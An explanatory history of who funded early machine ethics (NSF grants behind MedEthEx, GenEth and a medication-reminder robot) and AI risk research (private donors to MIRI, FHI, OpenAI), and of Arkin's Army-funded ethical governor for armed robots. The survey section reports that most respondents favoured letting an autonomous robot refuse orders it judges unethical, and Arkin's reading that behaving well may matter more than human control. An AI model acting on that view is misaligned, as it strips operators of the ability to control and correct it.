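# Who Paid for Early Machine Ethics and Early AI Risk Research

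## What are the two fields, and how is such research paid for?

Machine ethics and AI risk research both took shape in the early 2000s, and both deal with the behaviour of intelligent machines, but their founders asked different questions and mostly looked to different funders. Public science agencies and military research offices funded machine ethics, while wealthy individuals, and later philanthropic foundations, funded AI risk research.

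Machine ethics is the attempt to give machines ethical principles, or a procedure for making ethical decisions, so that they can act without a person supervising every step. Its founders include the computer scientist Michael Anderson, the philosophers Susan Leigh Anderson, James Moor and Colin Allen, and the ethicist Wendell Wallach. The usual starting date is 2005, when the main American society for AI research held a symposium on the subject, although Allen and two co-authors had written about artificial moral agents in 2000. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson separate the field from the older study of how people ought to use computers, and they use Moor's distinction between "implicit" and "explicit" ethical agents. A cash machine programmed not to cheat the bank or the customer is an implicit ethical agent, because its designers did the ethical thinking. An explicit ethical agent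 would have its own principles and use them to choose between actions, much as a chess program assesses moves. Susan Leigh Anderson considered the explicit agent the field's ultimate goal, while some of her colleagues did not want machines to make ethical decisions at all. The field's examples included a robot, already in production, that reminds a patient to take her medication and lectures her about it.

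AI risk research studies whether a machine far more capable than people could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, and how to prevent that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000; it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, the institute at first wanted to speed up the arrival of a machine better than humans at any cognitive task. It turned to the dangers of such a machine in 2005. That year (2003 according to Campos and Schiff), the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied threats to human survival in general. Researchers at both institutes thought that it would be very hard to make such a machine share human values and that its abilities might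 grow suddenly. Only a minority had a background in technical AI research. AI alignment, the technical field that tries to make AI systems pursue intended goals, grew out of this work.

### Public money

A public agency normally awards research money by competition. It publishes a call for proposals, which sets out the subject, the sum available and who may apply. Researchers submit a plan of work, a budget and a description of the results they expect. Other specialists then read and grade the proposals, which is called peer review. A program officer, the agency official in charge of the area, weighs those opinions and recommends which proposals to fund. The winners' universities receive a grant for a fixed term, usually a few years, and the researchers report on what they did with it.

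The main civilian funder of academic computer science in the United States is the National Science Foundation (NSF). The National Science Board (2005), which sets the NSF's policy, described to Congress how the NSF reviewed proposals, in the same year as the machine ethics symposium. The NSF received more than 40,000 proposals each year. Outside experts graded them from 1 to 5 and commented on two criteria, the intellectual merit of the work and its "broader impacts" on education and society. The rules required at least three reviews of each proposal, and the average in 2004 was six. Because money was short, the NSF funded fewer than a quarter of proposals in 2004 and rejected about a fifth of those with the top grade.

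Program officers had more power than the word "peer review" suggests. They chose the reviewers, and the reviewers only advised. An officer could pass over a high-scoring proposal for a weaker one, provided that the officer gave reasons in writing and persuaded a superior. Among the legitimate reasons, NSF guidance listed "capacity building in a new and promising research area", and NSF's *Merit Review Facts* encouraged officers to recommend work that reviewers thought risky. Officers could also skip outside review altogether for a Small Grant for Exploratory Research, a scheme for untested ideas with a ceiling of $200,000 and an average award of about $77,000 in 2004. They used it sparingly. Each officer could spend up to 5% of a programme's budget this way, but the grants came to 0.5% of the NSF's awards that year, as the National Science Board noted. For a field with few established specialists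 to vouch for it, one sympathetic official could therefore matter a good deal. (The rules have since loosened: McKenzie (2026), in *FYI science policy briefs*, reports that the NSF now requires only two reviewers, and in some cases only one from outside the agency.)

An agency working this way sees a detailed plan before it commits any money, and receives reports and publications afterwards. It can hold researchers to the work they described but can't require that the work succeed. If the results disappoint an officer, the main remedy is to turn down the next proposal.

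### Military money, "basic" and "applied"

Three US military funders appear in the history of machine ethics: the Army Research Office (ARO), the Office of Naval Research (ONR) and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). They too use calls for proposals, reviews and program officers, but they start from military needs.

Defense budgets classify research by how close it is to a product. The Department of Defense's *Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation Appropriations* (2008) defines basic research as study aimed at understanding the fundamentals of a subject "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". Applied research looks for ways to meet a specific, identified need and may extend to designing prototypes. Basic research has budget code 6.1 and applied research has 6.2. These codes begin a scale that Sargent (2022), in *Department of Defense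 Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)*, follows through to upgrading equipment already in service. For example, a hypothetical study of how people assign blame would count as basic, while a study of whether a rescue robot could use the findings to decide which casualty to help would look applied.

Basic research in this sense can still have a military purpose. The department's definition ties it to "long-term national security needs" and describes it as the groundwork for later weapons and equipment. Under the department's current grant rules, in eCFR's *Title 32*, applied work cannot always be fully distinguished from the basic work it follows.

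The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) is the US Department of Defense's programme of large basic-research grants to teams that span several disciplines and usually several universities. Officials choose the topics each year. The Office of Naval Research's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2013 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program* listed 23 topics, from artificial cells to the computational foundations of moral cognition, each with at least one named official called a topic chief. A team first sent in a four-page "white paper". The topic chief told the team whether a full proposal of up to 25 pages was worth writing, and might suggest a different mix of partners. Military interest in the proposal counted as much as its scientific merit. Government staff could consult university scientists, but only the staff decided which teams received awards.

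In the 2014 round, 361 white papers led to 88 full proposals and only 24 awards, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD to Award $167 Million in Research Funding* (2014). The awards averaged about $7 million each over five years, far more than an exploratory grant from the NSF.

A military program officer sees more of the work than a civilian one and can ask for more. Under the 2013 call, a grant ran for three years, with an option for two more that depended partly on what the team had achieved. The money came in increments, and the team had to submit annual and final reports. The grants were unclassified. Officials also help guide the research. In the latest notice, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program*, copied on HigherGov, the department credits MURI's success to close management by program officers and "their active role in providing research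 guidance".

### Private money

Private donors need no call, no reviewers and no fixed term, though they may choose to have all of them.

An unrestricted gift lets an organisation decide how to use the money within its charitable purposes. It can spend the gift on salaries, rent, a conference or a change of research direction. The donor is backing people and a mission, and has no plan of work to check them against. The donor can see only what the organisation publishes, what its staff say in conversation and, for most American charities, an annual tax return that shows income, spending and the pay of senior staff. The donor can formally demand very little, but the prospect of another gift gives them strong influence over a small organisation that depends on a few people for money. MIRI was in this position in its early years, and Campos and Schiff name the investor Peter Thiel as its lead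 donor.

Organisations that depend on donations often raise them through matching drives. A large donor promises to add a dollar for every dollar that other people give by a deadline, up to a ceiling. If the ceiling is $100,000 and the public gives $60,000, the organisation receives $120,000. The large donor learns whether anyone else cares about the cause, and small donors learn that someone with money takes it seriously. Matching can make a small donation seem to achieve more than it does, since the large donor might have given the whole sum anyway.

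Project grants from foundations come closest to public funding. The foundation pays for specified work over a set period and can ask for a budget and progress reports. Its staff may decide without outside review, so a few people can act quickly and fund work that a panel would reject. The staff can also seek influence over the recipient. Campos and Schiff report that when critics attacked a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, to the AI company OpenAI, defenders replied that the money might have given the foundation more say in OpenAI's approach to safety.

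In regranting, a donor gives a lump sum to an intermediary, which chooses the final recipients. Elon Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, worked this way. The donor gives up control over individual grants but benefits from the intermediary's knowledge of the field. The process can look much like a public competition to applicants, with a call for proposals, a deadline and expert reviewers.

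Private funders of AI risk research also had trouble judging results, whichever method they used. An Army officer who pays for robot software can ask to see it run, but a donor who pays to reduce the chance of human extinction cannot observe whether that chance has fallen. Campos and Schiff point out that such donors have to rely on indirect signs of progress, which depend on disputed views about where AI is heading. In the early years, donors also could not judge researchers by their qualifications or past work, because there were no degree courses or track records in the subject. They had to rely largely on their trust in particular people, where funders in other fields could use peer review.

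### Awards, pledges, payments and spending

Figures for research funding describe at least four different quantities, and the sums are not comparable until one knows which is which.

An announced award is the most that a funder expects to pay over the life of a grant. The Department of Defense announced its 2014 awards subject to negotiation with the universities, funding from Congress in later years and satisfactory progress. In 2014 the ONR offered $7.5 million for research on moral reasoning in robots, according to Naval Technology. This figure is also an expected maximum, and spread evenly over five years it comes to $1.5 million a year for a team drawn from five universities.

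A pledge is a donor's promise to give money, which may have conditions or no payment date, and the donor may never pay all of it. Campos and Schiff write that Musk and others donated $1 billion to found OpenAI in 2015. But OpenAI's founders announced at the time that backers had committed that sum, and that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

Money paid out is money that has left the funder's account by a given date. Regranting makes it easy to count the same money twice, once when the donor pays the intermediary and again when the intermediary pays the researchers. Cumulative totals can also mislead. Campos and Schiff report $330 million for Open Philanthropy's AI risk grants, but that figure covers everything from the start of the programme in 2016 up to 2023.

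Annual spending is what the recipient spent in one year from all sources, including savings. It is the best guide to how many people were working. Comparing a five-year military award with one year of a charity's spending makes the military side look about five times too large.

### Main funding events, 2000 to 2017

| Date | Field | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | AI risk research | Eliezer Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute, later MIRI, with private donations |
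| 2005 | Machine ethics | The NSF awards a grant for work by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson |
| 2005 | AI risk research | FHI opens at Oxford, in a school that James Martin endowed |
| 2006 | Machine ethics | The ARO begins to fund Ronald Arkin's work on an ethical governor for armed robots |
| 2006 | AI risk research | Peter Thiel matches gifts to the Singularity Institute, up to $100,000 |
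| May 2014 | Machine ethics | The ONR's $7.5 million award for research on moral reasoning in robots becomes public |
| January 2015 | AI risk research | Elon Musk gives $10 million to the Future of Life Institute |
| July 2015 | AI risk research | The Future of Life Institute regrants about $7 million to 37 projects |
| December 2015 | AI risk research | OpenAI launches with pledges of $1 billion |
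| 2016 | AI risk research | Open Philanthropy begins its AI risk programme |
| March 2017 | AI risk research | Open Philanthropy announces a $30 million grant to OpenAI |

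## Which civilian agencies paid for early machine ethics?

In November 2004 the NSF approved a grant of $110,631 for a project called "Towards Machine Ethics", to run from January 2005 to December 2006. The award record, NSF's *SGER* (2005), lists three investigators: Michael Anderson at the University of Hartford, Susan Leigh Anderson at the University of Connecticut, and the computer scientist Chris Armen. Hartford received the money, which came to about $55,000 a year for the three of them. The Navy's 2014 award for moral reasoning in robots averaged about 27 times as much per year.

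The money came from the part of the NSF that funds computer science. NSF's *Ethics Education in Science and Engineering (EESE)* (2005) invited proposals for teaching ethics to graduate students in those fields. The Andersons wanted to put ethics into machines instead, so they took their idea to the computing side, where it had no established place.

### A grant for untested ideas

"SGER" stands for Small Grants for Exploratory Research, the scheme that needed no outside review. The NSF created it in 1989 after complaints that its reviewers were too conservative, according to Seiken's *NSF Program Attempts To Address Concerns Of Peer Review Critics*. The Scientist's *New NSF Program Supports Exploratory Research* describes the case of Richard Condit, a forest biologist at Princeton who wanted to study how trees in tropical forests are related. The NSF told him that his idea was great but rejected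 his application because he could not prove that the method would work. The new grants, at first limited to one year and $50,000, let such applicants test their methods.

Researchers could apply at any time of year, but NSF required them to first contact the relevant program officer, who could tell them whether the idea suited the scheme. Rules differed somewhat between departments. In October 2004, the month before the Andersons' award, NSF reviewed biologists' proposals for these grants only internally, and the grants normally lasted one year, occasionally two, with no renewal. The Andersons got two years and more money than the average exploratory grant.

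*Evaluating Transformative Research Programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013), an evaluation for the NSF, describes the scheme as a way to encourage officials to back risky research that might fail ordinary peer review. Machine ethics was a plausible candidate. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson recalled that most people at the turn of the century thought the idea belonged to science fiction. A panel of computer scientists might have agreed, but nobody can know, since the scheme made it possible to avoid ordinary review. Ephraim Glinert was the official in charge of the award, and his reasons for backing it are not public.

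Most exploratory grants did not produce dramatic results. The Federation of American Scientists reports that nearly 5,000 were awarded between 1990 and 2006, averaging about $54,000 each, and that researchers traced "transformative" results to more than 10% of the projects.

### What the Andersons promised and what they delivered

The investigators promised two prototype programs in the abstract of their proposal. One would use an ethical dimension "to its advantage", and the other would learn how to weigh competing duties. They also promised a website, a position paper setting out the aims of machine ethics and answering objections, and the symposium at AAAI, the American AI society, "tentatively planned for fall 2005".

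The symposium took place on schedule. Its papers included ones on Asimov's laws of robotics, on a mobile robot based on utilitarianism, and on whether machines should learn morality from rules or from experience (AAAI, 2005). Only three presentations dealt with working programs, and the programs were rudimentary. Organising the meeting was part of the work that the NSF had approved, so the grant helped bring the field together. It did not pay for most of the research presented there, which other people had done at other universities.

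The Andersons had started before they received the money. They date the idea to around 2000, and they presented a first paper, also called "Towards Machine Ethics", at a workshop in San Jose in 2004. In their Philosophy Now article, *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, they explain that Susan Leigh Anderson was drawn to the field largely by an old problem in the theory of duties.

The problem comes from the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross, who held in 1930 that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, doing good and avoiding harm. Each is "prima facie", meaning it binds unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross offered only intuition as a way to decide which duty is stronger in a given case. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) object in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* that people can then justify whatever they feel like doing by calling the convenient duty the strongest.

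They had first programmed a simpler theory. In their program Jeremy, named after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, the user entered how much pleasure or displeasure each action would cause each person, on a scale from 2 to −2, and how likely this was. Jeremy converted each likelihood to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplied it by the pleasure score, and added up the results for each action. If an action is somewhat likely to please one person very much (2 × 0.5 = 1) and very likely to displease another somewhat (−1 × 0.8 = −0.8), its total is 0.2. Jeremy recommended the action with the highest total. The team rejected the theory because it can justify killing one person to save five.

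### A patient refuses treatment

The next program, MedEthEx, handled a single dilemma from medical ethics. When a competent adult refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended, should the health worker try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision as final? The team chose medicine partly because ethicists agree more often there than in other fields and because Susan Leigh Anderson knew the subject.

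MedEthEx scores each of the two possible actions on three duties: to prevent harm, to do good, and to respect the patient's autonomy. Each score ranges from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction). Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy, because it questions the patient's wishes. Accepting the patient's decision scores +2 for autonomy if the decision is fully autonomous, and +1 if the patient is misinformed, under pressure, or affected by something such as depression.

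There are 18 possible cases, which combine three levels of possible harm (nil, moderate or severe), three levels of lost benefit (nil, moderate or large), and whether the decision is fully autonomous. The team gave the program only four of them, with answers taken from the work of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist.

| Refused treatment | Trying again: harm, good, autonomy | Accepting: harm, good, autonomy | Experts' answer |
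|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic for a probably fatal infection, refused for long-held religious reasons | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| Medicine to ease the symptoms of a passing virus, refused because of false rumours | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, refused by a patient who denies having cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| Safe surgery to remove a disfiguring growth, refused out of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

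The program compares two actions by subtracting the scores of one from those of the other. In the antibiotic case, accepting scores 4 points lower than trying again on harm, 4 points lower on good and 3 points higher on autonomy, but the experts still prefer it. Each case also provides a counterexample automatically, because if accepting is better than trying again, then trying again is not better than accepting.

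To find a general rule, the team used inductive logic programming, which searches for logical conditions that fit a set of examples. The program starts with the rule that every action is better than every other. This rule covers all four correct answers but also the four reversed ones, so the program adds conditions until the rule covers all of the correct answers and none of the reversed ones.

MedEthEx ended up with four sets of conditions, and an action wins if it meets any one of them. One set requires the action to be at least 1 point ahead on harm and no more than 2 points behind on autonomy, whatever its score for doing good. Suppose a patient misunderstands what an injection is for and refuses it, and the injection would prevent moderate harm but bring no other benefit. This was not one of the four cases. Trying again to persuade the patient scores +1 on harm, 0 on doing good and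 −1 on autonomy, while accepting the refusal scores −1, 0 and +1. Trying again is therefore 2 points ahead on harm and 2 behind on autonomy, which meets the conditions, so the program recommends it.

Under the rule, a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or lose a large benefit. This means accepting the refusal in 11 of the 18 cases and challenging it in the other 7. Ethicists agreed with the program's answers to the 14 cases it was not trained on. The Andersons considered the rule a real philosophical result. As far as they knew, nobody had stated it before, and it supports Ross's view that causing harm is worse than failing to do good.

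The result is small, however, because someone with the four answers could work out much the same rule on paper. The greater weight of harm depends on the contrast between the virus patient and the cancer patient, whose scores differ only on harm. A person must also make the hardest judgement, whether a frightened or devout patient is deciding freely, when entering the scores before the program starts. Anderson and colleagues point out that the program can learn only where experts already agree. They had evidence that the method could work in one narrow area, which is roughly what an exploratory grant is meant to produce.

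The team had promised a program that would learn "weights" for the duties, but switched to logical rules after finding that weighted sums could not express how the duties relate to each other. The NSF grant allowed this change. The team's 2006 article on MedEthEx does not acknowledge the grant, but a 2007 article by the Andersons describing the same program does, so the link between the grant and MedEthEx is fairly secure.

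### The robot, and two more awards

The Andersons' best-known achievement is harder to attribute to the NSF. In 2010 they programmed Nao, a toddler-sized humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics, to remind patients to take their medicine. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) explains that a doctor first tells the robot when the medicine is due, how much harm could come from missing it, how much good it could do, and how long each effect would take. The robot's scores for the three duties then change as time passes. It reminds the patient once the rule favours doing so, and e-mails the doctor if the patient keeps refusing and could be harmed or lose considerable benefit. The Andersons believed it was the first robot to act on an ethical principle.

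The robot appeared after the first NSF award ended in December 2006 and before the next began in September 2011. Neither the Andersons' magazine article nor *The Ethical Robot*, their university's account in UConn Today, mentions a grant, although popular articles seldom do. The NSF had paid for work on the rule in the robot's program and for an early software version of the reminder system, but probably not for putting it into a robot.

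The 2011 award was worth $76,243 and ran until May 2015. It came from EAGER, the scheme for exploratory research that had replaced the earlier small grants. According to NSF's *EAGER* (2011), Michael Anderson's team would build a general system for discovering ethical principles and have independent experts evaluate the results. The Andersons published the system in *GenEth* (2014). An ethicist describes cases to it and gives the right answers. If the program's descriptions of two cases are identical but the answers are opposite, it flags the contradiction, and the ethicist has to add the ethically relevant difference. Franz, the company whose programming tools the Andersons used, credits both NSF awards and the Andersons' two universities on its own *GenEth* page.

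The promised evaluation used 28 questions on reminding patients, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and driving. Five ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of their 140 answers, or 88%. One of them, the project's own ethicist, agreed every time, and without her the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions repeated cases used to train the system, so the test measures whether other ethicists shared the project's judgements more than how well the system handles new situations.

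A third award paid for work on robots that look after elderly people. Anderson planned to simulate an assisted-living home, guide a virtual robot through it by an ethical principle, and then repeat the exercise with a real robot in a laboratory, as the abstract from NSF sets out. A later poster, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, in *Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, acknowledges all three awards and no other funder. (Susan Leigh Anderson had received money from NASA and the National Endowment for the Humanities during her career, but there is no sign that either paid for machine ethics.)

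Glinert was the program officer for all three awards. The first two, which totaled $186,874, came from schemes for exploratory research, and the third award's abstract also describes its project as exploratory. So for about a decade the NSF kept paying small sums for machine ethics through one official, without the Andersons moving up to a large standard grant. It is unclear whether they ever applied for one, because the NSF does not publish rejected proposals.

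### Public money outside the United States

European public bodies also paid for work on robots and ethics in these years, but most of it concerned the ethics of the people who build and use robots. The European Commission funded ETHICBOTS, a project led from the University of Naples from 2005 to 2008. Its philosophers and engineers examined the moral problems of connecting people with robots, implants and software agents. A robotics research network that the Commission financed sponsored a 2006 workshop in Genoa, led by the roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio. The workshop produced a roadmap for what Veruggio called roboethics, the human ethics of robots' designers, manufacturers and users. He expressly distinguished this from giving robots an ethics of their own.

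The UK research councils for engineering and for the arts and humanities went further in the same direction. In 2010 they brought experts together to write principles of robotics. The five principles treat robots as products and make people, not the robots, responsible for them. This does not quite contradict the Andersons, who thought that a machine could choose the right action without being morally responsible for it. But the principles gave researchers little reason to expect public money for building ethical machines, and the meeting was held to draft guidance, not to set up a research programme.

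Britain later funded machine ethics in the narrower sense. In 2014, nearly ten years after the NSF's first award to the Andersons, its engineering council began supporting Verifiable Autonomy. This project at Liverpool, Sheffield and Bristol used mathematical proof to check the decisions of autonomous systems, including simple robots programmed to make ethical choices.

### Work on university salaries

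Much of the early work needed little money. A philosopher who asks whether Kant's ethics could run on a computer needs time, a library and a salary, which universities already provided. One or two academics with ordinary computers could write the small programs of the period. *Robot Be Good* describes two examples from outside the United States. In 2005 Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki, at Hokkaido University in Japan, proposed searching the web for what people generally consider acceptable, and in 2006 Marcello Guarini, at the University of Windsor in Canada, suggested training a neural network on moral cases.

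Nobody has added up how much of this work had a dedicated grant, and universities do not record how many hours their professors spend on a particular idea. The Andersons' case gives some sense of how much work was funded, though they were better funded than a philosopher working alone. They worked on machine ethics for several years before their first award, and 56 of the 125 months between January 2005 and May 2015 fell in the gap between that award and the second. During that gap they built their robot and prepared a book on the field. Michael Anderson held a post at Hartford during this time, and Susan Leigh Anderson was a professor, later emerita, at Connecticut.

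## Why did the US Army fund an ethical governor for armed robots?

In July 2006, a few months before the Andersons' first NSF grant ran out, the Army Research Office began paying Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, to work on ethics for armed robots. The three-year contract, W911NF-06-1-0252, was worth $290,000 according to Georgia Tech's *Robot Ethics Proposal Funded By DoD* (2006), which other accounts round up to $300,000. That is about $97,000 a year, less than twice what the NSF was paying the Andersons' team.

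### "A hard sell"

Arkin had been working on robots for two decades, largely for military sponsors, and he had access to the people who planned Army research. He brought up ethics at a meeting on future projects, where the main topic was the military's heavy investment in robots. In Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots*, he recalls that to his surprise "I wasn't laughed out of the room". The proposal was still "a hard sell", and the grant was far smaller than any of his earlier defence grants. He suggested that the sum might reflect how enthusiastic the Defense Department was about the subject.

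Arkin wanted fewer civilians to die in war. He thought that robots might behave more humanely than soldiers under great stress, and Georgia Tech's announcement cites the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq as an example of the conduct he had in mind. Most of what is public about the Army's reasons also comes from him. He said the military mainly wanted to win wars, but also worried that troops who broke the law would lead to war-crimes charges, lower morale, and hostility from local people. Armies train soldiers to obey the laws of war for these reasons, and he argued that their robots had to obey them too.

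In the proposal, Arkin also offered to help the Army by finding out which uses of armed robots people would accept, warning commanders about the ethical consequences of their tactics, and making clear who was responsible when a robot killed someone. Georgia Tech called the study a contribution "toward the deployment of intelligent robotic weaponry". The same research could therefore both restrain armed robots and make them easier to introduce. Arkin was aware of this. In *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a talk to the defence industry, Arkin (2014) lists among the arguments against autonomous weapons the risk that the military would co-opt such work as a justification.

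The Army paid for the project from its basic research budget, even though one of the project's two objectives was to put an ethical code into a robot's controller. The final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), gives the account number as 611102, which falls under code 6.1, basic research. It also lists the people the grant supported: three graduate students at half time, an undergraduate at 38%, and Arkin at 10%. Their work led to seven refereed papers, a book and 26 talks, one of them for an Army Science Board study of armed ground robots.

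### What people thought of robots that kill

In the first year Arkin and Lilia Moshkina, one of the graduate students, ran an online survey of people with military experience, robotics researchers, policymakers and the general public. They asked about a human soldier, a robot that acts as an extension of a soldier, and a robot that acts on its own. The survey closed in October 2007.

Respondents accepted the human soldier most readily, a robot under a soldier's control less, and an autonomous robot least, with the biggest drop between the two kinds of robot. Fifty-six percent of them found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life, whether in open warfare or in covert operations. They were most comfortable with robots doing reconnaissance and least comfortable with robots controlling crowds, and 69% thought that robots would make it easier to start wars.

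Other answers supported Arkin's plan. Most respondents (72%) thought the laws of war and similar standards apply to robots, and 66% wanted robots to meet higher standards than soldiers do. Soldiers and policymakers were more likely than the other two groups to want the same standards for robots and soldiers. Most respondents (59%) believed an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. Arkin took this to mean that people may care more about a robot behaving well than about keeping it under human control.

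These results don't represent public opinion. The typical respondent was a highly educated American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology and robots, and only 11% of respondents were women. Arkin's summary for the Army gives percentages but not the number of respondents, and the comparison between the four groups was qualitative. Since the general public was the least accepting group in most cases, a more representative sample might well have shown stronger opposition.

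### An "artificial conscience" in four parts

In the second year Arkin designed the system, and in the third his team built prototypes. The design had four parts:

- The ethical governor checks each lethal action that the robot proposes and can block it.
- Ethical behavioural control builds the same limits into the robot's behaviour from the start, so that it proposes fewer unlawful actions.
- The ethical adaptor changes the robot's behaviour after something has gone wrong. The team based it on a psychological model of guilt.
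- The responsibility advisor deals with the human operator. If the robot refuses to fire, it explains why.

The team built prototypes of the governor, the adaptor and the advisor. An operator could always order the robot not to shoot. The robot's right to refuse an order to shoot was weaker than the survey question might suggest, because two people together could override its refusal. Military lawyers would then receive a message about the override, which Arkin hoped would discourage soldiers from forcing illegal attacks.

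### How the governor reaches a decision

The governor is named after the device that keeps a steam engine at a safe speed. The ethical governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. When the chosen action involves lethal force, the governor goes through five steps.

1. It gathers evidence. Data from sensors, maps and mission orders become simple statements, for example that the target is in an area where orders permit attacks, or that it is close to a hospital.
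2. It checks the prohibitions. Some come from the laws of war, such as the ban on attacking hospitals. They stay in place from one mission to the next, and changing them takes a special two-key authorisation. Others come from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may fire, and differ between missions. A single broken prohibition blocks the attack.
3. It looks for an obligation. The robot may not attack just because nothing forbids it. At least one rule of engagement must require the attack.
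4. It estimates collateral damage. Starting with the most effective weapon, it tries each release position that would destroy the target, throws out those that break a prohibition, and keeps the one that would do the least harm. If this is still too much harm for a target of that importance, it moves on to a less powerful weapon.
5. It permits the attack or suppresses it. After a suppression the robot continues its mission, and the governor reports which rule stood in the way.

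For the fourth step, the team rated the importance of a target, or "military necessity", from 1 to 5. The governor allowed no collateral damage at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5. The team made up these limits and the weapons data for the demonstration.

### A convoy beside a hospital

The team tested the governor on a simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. The drone's ordinary software proposed to attack every enemy it identified, so only the governor could prevent an attack. In one test, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. Targets in the area had a military necessity value of 2.

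The convoy was in a permitted area, and the rules of engagement obliged the drone to engage enemy convoys. The governor then considered the bomb because the team had given it a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy. It rejected one release position because the blast would have damaged the hospital, then searched until it found one that spared both the hospital and the apartment building. The people in the taxi might still die, but the governor classified this as an acceptable amount of collateral damage and let the drone drop the bomb.

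The governor stops searching at the first weapon that stays within the limit, so it found the least harmful way to use the bomb without evaluating a Hellfire missile. By the team's figures, a bomb could harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away and a missile only up to 20 feet. A missile might therefore have spared the taxi, but it had only a 20% chance of destroying the convoy.

In another test, the drone came across enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. Arkin connects this test with a September 2006 news story about the US military declining to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

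In both tests, the governor's input already included the most important fact, that these people were the enemy. Arkin assumed that robots would one day be able to identify targets accurately in battle, and designed the governor to act on that information.

### Can a machine tell who is a combatant?

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, and Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School, rejected this assumption. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish combatants from civilians. Sharkey argued that no machine could do this reliably, especially where fighters wear no uniform, because the distinction depends on understanding what people are doing and why. For example, if fighters force a child to carry an empty rifle, a machine may classify the child as a combatant.

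The law also forbids attacks in which the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. There is no common unit for the two, so a commander has to make a judgement and answer for it. Asaro held that under the law a human being is expected to make this judgement, and that a calculation can't replace the deliberation. With the governor, somebody had already decided how many civilian deaths destroying a convoy could justify, and the machine only looked up the limit in a table. *Trust or Bust* (2024), a paper on the trustworthiness of autonomous weapons, finds that there is still no practical strategy for evaluating proportionality in complex military situations.

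Arkin replied that robots did not have to be perfect, only better than human soldiers. He cited a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Both groups were also more likely to report mistreating civilians when they were angry. Arkin argued that a robot has no anger and, because it does not need to protect itself, can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target.

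Arkin also limited his claim to robots working alongside soldiers in wars between states, in places with few civilians, on tasks such as guarding a perimeter, countering snipers or clearing rooms. *Seeking the ethical robot* (McNally, 2014) describes a talk in which he told Army researchers that giving robots human moral reasoning any time soon was "not possible", but that he did know how to give them constraints.

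The reply works better against some failures than others. A robot without anger will not kill out of revenge, but it can still mistake a farmer for an insurgent. Nobody had measured robots' error rate in battle, so nobody could know whether they would do better overall. Restricting the missions helps, because a robot that guards an empty border strip rarely has to recognise a civilian. It helps much less when the mission is clearing rooms, where families may be hiding. Arkin himself listed recognising combatants, noticing that an enemy has surrendered, and judging military necessity in the field as unsolved problems. He supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons rather than a ban.

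Some critics would object even to a robot that made no mistakes. In September 2026 the political theorist Elke Schwarz argued in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* that the right question is whether present choices are leading to a more violent future, not how to make weapons comply with the law. Arkin's respondents shared some of this worry when they said robots would make wars easier to start. The governor cannot address that worry because it operates only once a war has begun.

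### Did the Army ever use it?

There is no public evidence that the US military has ever put the governor into a weapon. Soon after the project ended, Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers hand in their work to the Defense Department and "get little or no feedback". Five years later, he still described the governor as a proof of concept that had passed tests in simulation, and he noted that the military did not yet list reducing ethical violations among its reasons for using robots.

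The Army had paid for basic research, so it had never committed to using the result. By 2014 another sponsor, the NSF, was paying Arkin to apply the ethical architecture to healthcare for people with Parkinson's disease.

### From restraining weapons to grading them

Arkin's list of unsolved problems in 2014 also included benchmarks for ethical machines. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, took up that problem in January 2024, when it invited proposals for a programme named after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) sets out a 24-month plan to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how well an autonomous weapon behaves in it.

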